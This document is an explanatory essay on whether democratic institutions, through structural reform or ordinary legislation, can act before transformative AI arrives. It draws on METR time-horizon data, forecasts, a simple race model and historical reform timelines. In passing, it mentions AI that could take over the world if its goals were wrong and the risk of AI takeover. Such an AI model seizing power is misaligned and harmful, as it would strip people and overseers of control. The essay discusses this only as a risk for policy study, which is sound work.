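# Whether democratic institutions can be reformed in time to govern transformative AI, and what can be done in the meantime

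## What would be reformed, and how fast AI is advancing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Democratic institutions are the bodies and rules through which a population governs itself: elections, legislatures, courts, agencies that answer to elected officials, and the laws on who may vote, hold office and spend money on campaigns. Whether those institutions can govern transformative AI depends partly on how fast a democracy can change its rules, or act under the rules it has, and how fast a handful of companies are improving their AI systems.

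The leading developers say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) defines AGI as a non-biological system that can perform any human cognitive function at the level of the median human or better. Because this definition concerns what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, a model could qualify as AGI years before it transformed anything if firms and governments were slow to adopt it.

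### Four levels of political action

Structural reform changes the rules by which a country makes political decisions. One example is switching from single-member districts to proportional representation in parliamentary elections.

Ordinary legislation does not change those rules. A legislature uses its usual procedure to pass a statute, such as one requiring frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to undergo independent audits.

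Governments can also act without new laws by using powers they already have. For example, when a consumer-protection agency orders an AI company to hand over its safety records, it uses authority that an earlier legislature gave it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it is giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Because this is a private commitment, the access lasts only as long as company policy allows.

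The levels differ in how many people have to agree and in who can undo the result. A company's management can make a commitment in a week and drop it just as quickly. A new voting system needs the consent of many politicians who won their seats under the old one. Anyone who claims that democracy is too slow for AI therefore needs to specify which level they mean.

### The case for democratic control

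Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They argue from the principle that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, so their case does not depend on AI being dangerous. AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation, and a few people at a few companies are now choosing whether to build it. A company's board cannot represent everyone whose life the technology would change. They conclude that the public should decide whether anyone builds AGI at all, and what guardrails to put around it. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

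A critic could reply that companies built the railways and the smartphone without a referendum. The argument then depends on how large and irreversible the effects of AGI would be, which forecasters dispute. Cloning is also an easier case than AGI, because no company had tens of billions of dollars at stake in it.

Some developers already consult the public about how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because the developers still set the agenda and decide which questions are open. When the public interest conflicts with the return on investment, for instance over which data to train on, Lazar and Pascal expect developers to choose the return. They would add deep public oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

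Their last argument applies even if engineers make AGI safe and obedient. Such a system would probably be better than most people at designing and enforcing rules. Agencies, schools and workplaces would be tempted to hand that work over, and later to let the system choose the priorities too. Human supervisors would be a weak check, because research on automation has long found that people are bad at standing by to oversee machines. Institutions run by people must therefore be able to exercise control and be in the habit of doing so. The pair write that this "may well require rethinking the aging institutions of constitutional democracy itself". In February 2024, they also reported that the leading developers expected AGI in two to five years.

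### How METR measures the pace

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of computer tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

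P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; the agent is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily do two hours of every job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR compares its human testers to new hires who do not know the project.

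On this measure GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few tasks to fix an upper bound. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

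The trend looks faster when measured from a later starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Replacing the old suite with the new one cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, on largely the same models.

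*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update released on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

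These differences become large over the life of a parliament. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year requires between five and six doublings. If the trend holds, that would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or more than three years at seven months per doubling.

The models did much worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress has clearly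 accelerated since the first reasoning models of 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this objection with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. He finds far shorter time horizons on that work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so his evidence covers only part of the industry. Time horizons are good evidence about coding and other checkable work, but considerably weaker evidence about the messy jobs that make up most of an economy.

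### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems began to do a large share of AI research, progress would be faster than past trends suggest. Developers' self-reported figures suggest movement in that direction. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Anthropic's numbers have Claude doing almost none of the company's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

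In one outside assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The overall speedup METR found is much smaller than the 12-fold increase in productivity that staff estimated for themselves.

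Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the public evidence differently. One recent model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and after allowing for that he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, but Anthropic withheld that evidence, so accepting his reply means trusting METR's judgment. Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

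### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revised dates for its AI forecasts. The relevant posts from 2026 are *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November).

| Forecast | Milestone | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
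| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

By definition, an automated coder has to replace only one profession inside one kind of company, while top-expert-dominating AI has to be able to do all white-collar work.

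The April forecast predates METR's report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures forecasters to move their dates much earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, for example, went from about 2030 to 2027. This shift is why the November post gives an earlier date than the April forecast for a more demanding milestone. All the group's November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and its members warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors.

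The group has changed its dates before. Isshiki (一色), a Japanese technology editor, reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put the automated coder at May 2031, roughly four years later than its earlier work. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was back to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. A forecast that moves by years within months is weak support for any particular date, although the 2026 revisions have consistently moved towards earlier dates.

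Others who take the early dates seriously are less sure of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it would fail should the decisive events come later.

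## The argument that structural reform will come too late

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a campaign to change the voting system may succeed only after the events its supporters hoped to influence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point in a reply to a reader of his essay *Racing through a minefield* (2022).

The essay considers the choices of a developer close to building very powerful AI, who could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast or let someone less careful build it first by moving too slowly. The reader doubted that present governments could handle this situation, for instance by monitoring AI projects worldwide, and was drawn to new institutions instead. These included better voting systems, cities with their own experimental laws, and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as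 forecasts. But the reader also recognized that advanced AI might come soon, while these ideas might need decades to grow from small experiments into something that influences national decisions.

Karnofsky called better institutions a good goal but gave two reasons for working on other things. He agreed that the "timelines don't match up" problem was big. He also thought it very hard to find a reform that would improve decisions in general, because the long-run effects of any one reform, such as a new voting system, are hard to predict as circumstances change. He wanted to first work out which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help the world judge those measures and act on them.

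### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may well arrive within a few years.
2. Structural reform usually takes longer than that to pass and take effect.
3. A reform can help a country govern the arrival of transformative AI only if it is in force by then.
4. Nobody can predict well how a general reform, such as a new voting system, would affect AI policy in the long run.
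5. The effort that goes into structural reform could go into specific measures that existing institutions are able to adopt.
6. Therefore, people who want AI governed well should put most of their effort into specific measures and work through the institutions they have.

Someone can accept this conclusion about priorities and still believe that proportional representation would make their country better governed. Karnofsky's reply does not mention money. Showing that AI safety advocates must raise and spend political money as their opponents do would require a further premise, that legislators under the present rules respond mainly to donors, as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has long argued of the US Congress.

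### Support for the premises

AI policy writers often point to the speed of AI development. *Radical Optionality* says that earlier technologies took decades to go from fundamental breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI advances in months and regulators struggle to keep up. Governments risk writing bad rules on poor information if they act early, but may miss the chance to act if they wait.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and packs a century of technological progress into a decade. In its thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In practice, people would think no faster, and many institutions would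 keep their existing schedules. The paper gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose advisers met to discuss the first Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If an agency took weeks to arrange a meeting during a pandemic, a legislature is unlikely to rewrite its own electoral law quickly.

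The paper nevertheless concludes that because institutions are slow, work on improving them should start early, while it may still be feasible and before the explosion begins, although Karnofsky's argument might seem to rule this out. Most of its proposals for government are modest, such as letting civil servants use the best AI models, paying technical experts more, and dropping hiring procedures that reject skilled people without formal qualifications. None of these would change how a country holds elections or makes laws, so the paper fits Karnofsky's preference for targeted changes better than it fits a campaign for a new voting system.

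80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, rated voting reform a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, according to the entry *Electoral reform*. In 2025 it took "improving institutional decision making" off its list of pressing problems while expanding its coverage of AI, but this is weaker evidence that reform will come too late than it may appear. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation had found it confusing to rank general ways of solving problems against the problems themselves, a reason unrelated to timelines. 80,000 Hours still considers the subject very important.

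Some people who follow the industry doubt the early dates. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney reports that researchers at the AI companies see a realistic chance of recursive self-improvement starting within 12 to 24 months. But he also cites the economist's reply that bottlenecks are everywhere, and he thinks it plausible that AI won't transform the world as soon as its builders expect.

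Karnofsky's doubt about predicting the effects of reform also applies to the measures he prefers. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin about ordinary AI regulation, the policy analyst Dean Ball says that nobody yet knows enough about the shape and economics of AI to govern it well. Wiblin summarises the danger by saying that early rules could target rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, or set thresholds for individual models when governments should regulate companies. If unpredictability is a reason to avoid a new voting system, it is also some reason to hesitate over an AI statute. The statute still has an advantage because its aim is narrower and a legislature can usually amend it more easily, but premise 4 alone does not establish this advantage.

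### A simple model of the race

The claim about timing becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that the adoption of a reform and the arrival of transformative AI are independent random events, each with a constant chance of happening per year. Let *m_R* be the median wait for the reform's adoption and *m_A* the median wait for transformative AI. The reform then takes a fixed lag of *L* years to come into force after adoption. The chance that it takes effect first is

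P(reform takes effect first) = 2^(−*L*/*m_A*) × *m_A*/(*m_A* + *m_R*)

The fraction is the chance that the legislature adopts the reform before AI arrives. With constant rates, each event's rate is proportional to one divided by its median wait, and the chance that adoption comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. After adoption, AI must still not arrive for *L* years. The chance of that halves with every *m_A* years of lag, which gives the power of two.

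For a reform with a median wait of 10 years and a lag of two years, the fraction is 4/14, or 0.29, if the median wait for transformative AI is 4 years. The lag multiplies this by 0.71, so the reform has about a 20% chance of coming in time. If the median wait for AI is 24 years, the chance is about 67%. The table gives results for other waits, with the lag kept at two years.

| Median wait for transformative AI | Reform median 5 years | Reform median 10 years | Reform median 20 years |
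|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 4 years | 31% | 20% | 12% |
| 12 years | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| 24 years | 78% | 67% | 51% |

These inputs are illustrative, and how long reforms have taken historically is a separate question. The table shows that the wait for AI matters at least as much as the wait for reform. A very slow reform has a 50% chance of coming in time if AI is expected in 24 years, while a fast one has about a one-in-seven chance if AI is expected in two.

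Structural reform could be worth the effort even with a 20% chance of arriving in time, because it might do a great deal of good if it did. But it should be compared with the alternatives. Suppose an AI statute has a median wait of two years and a lag of one. If AI is four years away at the median, the statute has a 56% chance of taking effect first, so structural reform would have to do nearly three times as much good to match the statute's expected benefit for the same effort. If AI is 24 years away at the median, the statute's chance is 90%, and structural reform would have to do only about a third more good.

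The assumption of constant rates is wrong in ways that affect the result. It gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and it makes very late arrivals rare. With a median of 12 years, the model gives a 90% chance of arrival within 40 years. Forecasters often allow for much longer delays, which would raise the reform's chances. Reform does not come at a steady rate either, since legislatures may ignore a proposal for decades and then pass it within months of a scandal.

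Reform and the arrival of transformative AI are also not independent. A serious AI incident could anger voters enough to bring reform forward. If it cut the median wait for reform from 10 years to 5, the chance of success in the four-year case would rise from 20% to 31%. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to fund campaigns against reform. If this doubled the wait to 20 years, the chance would fall to 12%. Fast progress in AI makes both such an incident and such campaigns more likely, so assuming independence could make the estimate either too high or too low.

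The model also counts any reform that arrives in time as a success, which leaves out Karnofsky's worry about unpredictable effects. If only half of the reforms that arrived in time improved AI policy, the 20% would fall to 10%.

### Spreading effort across timelines

The argument gives most weight to short timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that this is a mistake, because informed people disagree too much about when transformative AI will arrive for anyone to plan around a single year. He forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

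Ord finds a similarly wide range in the forecasts of people known for early dates. Kokotajlo's median at the time, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2030. Ord calculates that this forecast gives a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier, so the share for the current term would presumably be larger now. Even so, a plan that works only if such AI arrives in the most likely term leaves out most of the possibilities.

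Ord applies the idea to his own work on a book, which he reckons takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. More generally, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. His examples of such work include building movements, founding research fields and rising through a government department. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives an example from arms control of what long thought can produce. American and Soviet negotiators wanted to cut the number of nuclear bombers, and eventually someone realised that each side could saw its bombers in half where the other's spy planes would see it.

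This reasoning supports structural reform less than it supports writing a book, because an author largely controls when a book is finished, while reformers must wait for politicians or voters to agree. The discount also depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of transformative AI arriving is constant over time and the median wait is four years, a five-year project keeps 42% of its value. With a median of two years, it keeps 18%.

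A commenter on *Broad Timelines* puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. They accept that forecasts should be broad, but think most people should work on the early scenarios because fewer people are prepared for an early arrival, the danger is greater, and a world that resembles the present one is easier to plan for. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well. A voting system that takes effect in 2038 cannot affect events in 2028, for example, while an audit law passed next year could still be useful in 2040.

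In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) applies the related test of whether a policy remains strong without depending on each new forecast. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, and she considers a pause unusually robust to changing forecasts. A new voting system meant mainly to govern the arrival of AI does badly on her test.

The case for spreading effort is still strong enough that reform should not be abandoned altogether. If the four-year and 24-year medians are equally plausible, averaging the two results gives the ten-year reform a 43% chance of taking effect in time. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on voting rules may also achieve more by continuing that work than by starting again in AI policy. The argument from timing applies most strongly to people and money that could go to either kind of work.

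### Reform after transformative AI arrives

Reform could still be useful after transformative AI arrives, contrary to Premise 3, because elections, courts and legislatures may go on operating for years, with larger decisions to make. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* puts preventing autocracy first on its list of priorities beyond the risks of AI takeover and engineered pandemics. It predicts that power will concentrate once AI makes human labour worthless and the people who can spend the most on computing command the greatest cognitive abilities. Rules that limit a president or protect an opposition party would then matter more than they do now.

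A defender of the argument can reply that reformers might as well wait, since better AI will help them design better institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that work on a problem can wait only if AI will be able to help before the problem arises and before the opportunity to solve it closes. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, has limited value if AI will soon search far faster.

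Agreements to share power must be made before it is clear who would gain most from advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China knows this yet, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to share. Similarly, almost every American might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who learned that they stood to gain from a seizure would resist new limits. Terms of office cause a further delay, because whoever holds power when the decisive systems arrive may have won it years earlier.

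By this standard, some reforms are more urgent than others. A legislature could reasonably settle the details of a voting system later, provided that elections still decide who governs. But limits on how a president or an army uses AI need to be in place before anyone can abuse it. The objection therefore weakens premise 3, but it is not a defense of structural reform as a whole. Reform after transformative AI can still do good, but only if enough power remains in public hands to pass it.

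### The case for fixing democracy first

Other critics argue that reform has to come first, because if bad institutions are the reason governments handle AI badly, narrower remedies will fail for the same reason. *The most neglected intervention in effective altruism* makes a version of this case to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with limited resources. It proposes that American states replace party primaries with a single primary open to all candidates, from which four advance to the general election. The general election would use approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. The post argues that this would protect progress on every other cause, including AI safety, but concedes that the argument is somewhat speculative and rests on disputed empirical assumptions.

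Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gave a fuller diagnosis in a conference speech, *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023). He treats democracy as an information system that turns people's preferences into decisions and then collects feedback on the results. He argues that its eighteenth-century design now rewards small groups for pursuing their own interests at everyone else's expense, and that the rich and powerful use their influence to keep loopholes open. The system also tends to react after harm has happened, which was tolerable when one person could do only limited damage. Schneier expects AI to make the loopholes worse, for example by drafting small legislative clauses that quietly benefit a single company. If he is right, an AI safety statute would leave these faults in place, and the most powerful would be good at getting around it.

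But if this diagnosis is right, reform will take a long time. People who can keep a tax loophole open can also defend the electoral rules that serve them, and Schneier says that blocking progress in democracy is a way of hacking it. He describes his speech as "blue sky" thinking that takes no account of what is feasible today. He mentions assemblies chosen by lot and a system in which voters lend their votes to representatives of their choice, but he advocates neither.

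Putting reform first also means that the reform and then the statute must both be completed before transformative AI arrives. In the earlier example, with AI four years away at the median, the reform takes effect in time in 20% of cases. A statute started only afterwards succeeds in 56% of those, so both are in force in time only 11% of the time. A statute alone has a 56% chance. Waiting for reform would be worthwhile only if the reformed legislature produced a law about five times as valuable as one the existing legislature would pass. With AI 24 years away, the combined chance is 60%, against 90% for the statute alone, and a law one and a half times as valuable would be enough. "Fix democracy first" is therefore a reasonable strategy for someone with long timelines but a poor one for someone with short timelines, even if both accept everything Schneier says about existing institutions.

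The claim that flawed institutions cannot regulate dangerous technology is also too strong. Schneier's own examples include cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which governments regulate in detail. But aircraft regulators could learn from one crash at a time. If a failure of advanced AI could do irreversible damage, governments might not have that chance. This is a reason to write AI laws that anticipate determined evasion, and to expect some of them to be weaker than their supporters want.

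### Political will

Another objection is that the argument identifies the wrong obstacle, because legislatures can act quickly when their members want to, and most members do not yet care enough about AI. Kuperman makes this point in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* against people who expect politicians to regulate AI once its abilities become alarming enough. He lists cases in which public support or clear evidence did not move Congress. Majorities of Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed than supported the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it is still in place. Asbestos causes cancer and kills thousands of Americans a year, but Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it only in 2016, and the agency did not ban chrysotile, a common form, until 2024. Kuperman concludes that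 Congress does not reliably pass even popular measures unless inaction threatens its members' re-election.

Three hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens, and a list of laws Congress passed within weeks of a crisis would give the opposite impression. The examples do show that public agreement is not enough. They also fit the case for reform better than Kuperman suggests, because when a legislature ignores a stable majority for more than a decade, its rules are at fault as well as its members' motives. But a shortage of political will is a greater obstacle to structural reform than to an AI statute, because reform requires incumbents to change the system that elected them, while most AI laws require them only to regulate someone else.

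Kuperman proposes changing the politicians, and he promotes a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A commenter objects, using invented odds, that if persuading the likely winners has a 10% chance of producing a treaty, it makes no sense to back an outsider with a 1% chance of election. Kuperman answers that the two plans support each other, because politicians will not listen until they see that voters care, and a campaign would help show them.

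The next regular federal elections are in November 2028, and the president elected then will take office in January 2029. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is 2027. If he is right, replacing politicians will also take too long, and electoral pressure can help in time only by changing the minds of those already in office.

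## How long democratic reform takes

The claim that structural reform will come too late assumes that it usually takes more than a few years. Whether it does depends on when the count starts. People with the power to adopt a proposal must first agree to consider it. Someone then drafts a text, a legislature or the voters adopt it, opponents may challenge it in court, and officials put it into practice. Campaigners can spend decades on the first stage, while the rest sometimes takes less than a year.

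### Three slow reforms

Until 1993 New Zealand elected its parliament by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins the seat. In 1981 a third party won 21% of the vote but only two of the 92 seats. The Labour government elected in 1984 set up a royal commission. On 11 December 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System (1986) recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), under which each party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the vote.

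Neither of New Zealand's major parties wanted mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). According to *Why did New Zealand change to MMP?*, a campaigner got the prime minister to promise a referendum in a live television debate before the 1987 election. Labour won but did not hold one. The National Party then promised a referendum in its 1990 manifesto, and the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, suggests that the idea might otherwise have died. In a non-binding referendum in 1992, 84.7% of voters chose change, on a turnout of 55% (New Zealand Electoral Commission, *A Royal Commission and two referendums*). The binding vote on 6 November 1993 was much closer, with 53.9% for MMP (Te Ara, *The 1992 referendum*). New Zealand held its first MMP election on 12 October 1996.

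New Zealand's government and its commission took about two and a half years to produce a detailed proposal. Voters adopted it almost seven years later, and implementation took three more years. MMP cut the number of district seats from 99 to 65, so officials had to redraw every boundary. *The transition to MMP, 1993-1996* dates this work to 1995. A three-year lag matters even if adoption is quick. In the simple model of the race with AI, if the median wait for transformative AI is four years and voters adopted a new system today, the first election under it would have a 60% chance of taking place before transformative AI arrives.

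Most of the delay in the McCain–Feingold Act, a US campaign finance law, came between drafting and adoption. Senators John McCain and Russ Feingold introduced the first version on 7 September 1995 and, according to JURIST's *The McCain-Feingold Act*, brought a modified bill to each later Congress. The Senate passed a version on 2 April 2001, the House passed its companion on 14 February 2002, and President Bush signed the law on 27 March 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Over those six and a half years, the sponsors dropped voluntary spending limits and free broadcast time for candidates but kept a ban on "soft money", donations to parties that federal election law had not regulated.

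In *The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act and Congressional Elections*, Herrnson counts scandals among the usual catalysts of campaign finance laws. The energy company Enron, a large political donor, collapsed about ten weeks before the House voted on the act. The Senate had already passed its bill, so the scandal explains only part of why the act passed. The Supreme Court upheld most of the act in December 2003 and struck down its restrictions on corporate election advertising in 2010.

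Ireland moved faster on abortion, which its constitution had banned in almost all cases since 1983. This reform concerned a right rather than the rules of government, but it had to follow the same procedure as any other constitutional amendment. A citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen by lot first met on 15 October 2016 and voted on the question in April 2017. A parliamentary committee reported that December, both houses passed the amendment bill in March 2018, and 66.4% of voters approved it on 25 May. Court challenges to the result delayed the president's signature until September. Parliament passed the accompanying statute in December, and abortion services began on 1 January 2019.

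The delays in Ireland and New Zealand both count as "slow democracy", but the two countries spent the time differently. Ireland spent most of the 19 months between its assembly's first meeting and the referendum hearing evidence and debating it. New Zealand waited seven years largely because two parties avoided a vote.

### Veto players

Political scientists have a general explanation for such waits, based on veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A constitution can create veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Party politics can also create them, since a coalition government needs the consent of each party in it. Change is less likely when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each one is more united internally.

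In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls the set of policies that could replace the status quo its "winset". Suppose policies are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness and the current policy is at 3. Each veto player has an ideal point *x* and accepts any policy closer to *x* than the current one is. A player whose *x* is above 3 therefore accepts anything between 3 and 2*x* − 3.

When the status quo is 3, a player with an ideal of 6 accepts policies between 3 and 9, and one with an ideal of 4 accepts policies between 3 and 5, so they can agree on anything between 3 and 5. Adding a third player at 5, who accepts policies between 3 and 7, makes no difference, because that player accepts everything the player at 4 accepts. But a player with an ideal of 2 accepts only policies between 1 and 3. If that player has a veto, the winset is empty and nothing can pass. Counting vetoes can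 therefore mislead, since one player with distant views can block more than several with similar views.

A party that owes its seats to the current voting system may have its ideal at *x* = 3, in which case it will accept no change. This helps explain New Zealand, where a single-chamber parliament and normally a one-party government meant there was only one veto player by Tsebelis's count. The governing party could change the voting system but did not want to. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, since he claims only that countries with a single veto player *may* see large changes. *Constitutional rigidity matters*, which applies his approach to 94 democracies, likewise concludes that easy amendment rules are necessary but not sufficient for significant constitutional change.

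In the United States, many political bodies can block reform, and they often disagree. The usual route to a constitutional amendment requires approval by two-thirds of each house of Congress and then by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states can block one.

### Six fast laws

The American system has also acted within weeks. The table shows the number of days from the event that prompted each measure to its final adoption, and includes one British law for comparison.

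| Measure | Prompting event | Adoption | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima bombing, 6 August 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 360 |
| 26th Amendment (voting age of 18) | Supreme Court ruling, 21 December 1970 | 1 July 1971 | 192 |
| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
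| CARES Act (US pandemic relief) | WHO declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | WHO declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 14 |

A shock speeds up lawmaking by changing what happens if nobody acts. In the example above, if a crisis makes the current policy as bad as a policy of 0, the player at 2, who had blocked everything, will accept anything up to 4. All the players can then agree on a policy between 0 and 4. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices plunged that day, and four days later the House passed an amended bill by 263 to 171.

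The 26th Amendment owed its speed to a more mundane shock. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age to 18 by ordinary statute, but the Supreme Court ruled that it could do so only for federal elections, according to the Reagan Library. States now had to keep two lists of voters and perhaps buy new voting equipment, which The Henry Ford's *Old Enough to Vote* calls an "administrative nightmare". The status quo had become expensive for the state legislatures that would have to ratify the amendment. Congress proposed it on 23 March 1971, and the states finished ratifying it 100 days later. USAFacts names North Carolina, on 1 July, as the deciding state, while the National Constitution Center's *Just which state ratified the 26th Amendment* names Ohio, on the night of 30 June.

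The veto holders broadly agreed in most of these cases. The Senate passed the Patriot Act 98 to 1, the CARES Act 96 to 0 and the 26th Amendment 94 to 0. Without such agreement, a shock may not lead to any new law. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Sandy Hook, Connecticut, in December 2012, a Senate proposal to widen background checks on gun buyers got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A list of emergency laws omits cases like this one, so it can't show how often emergencies lead to legislation.

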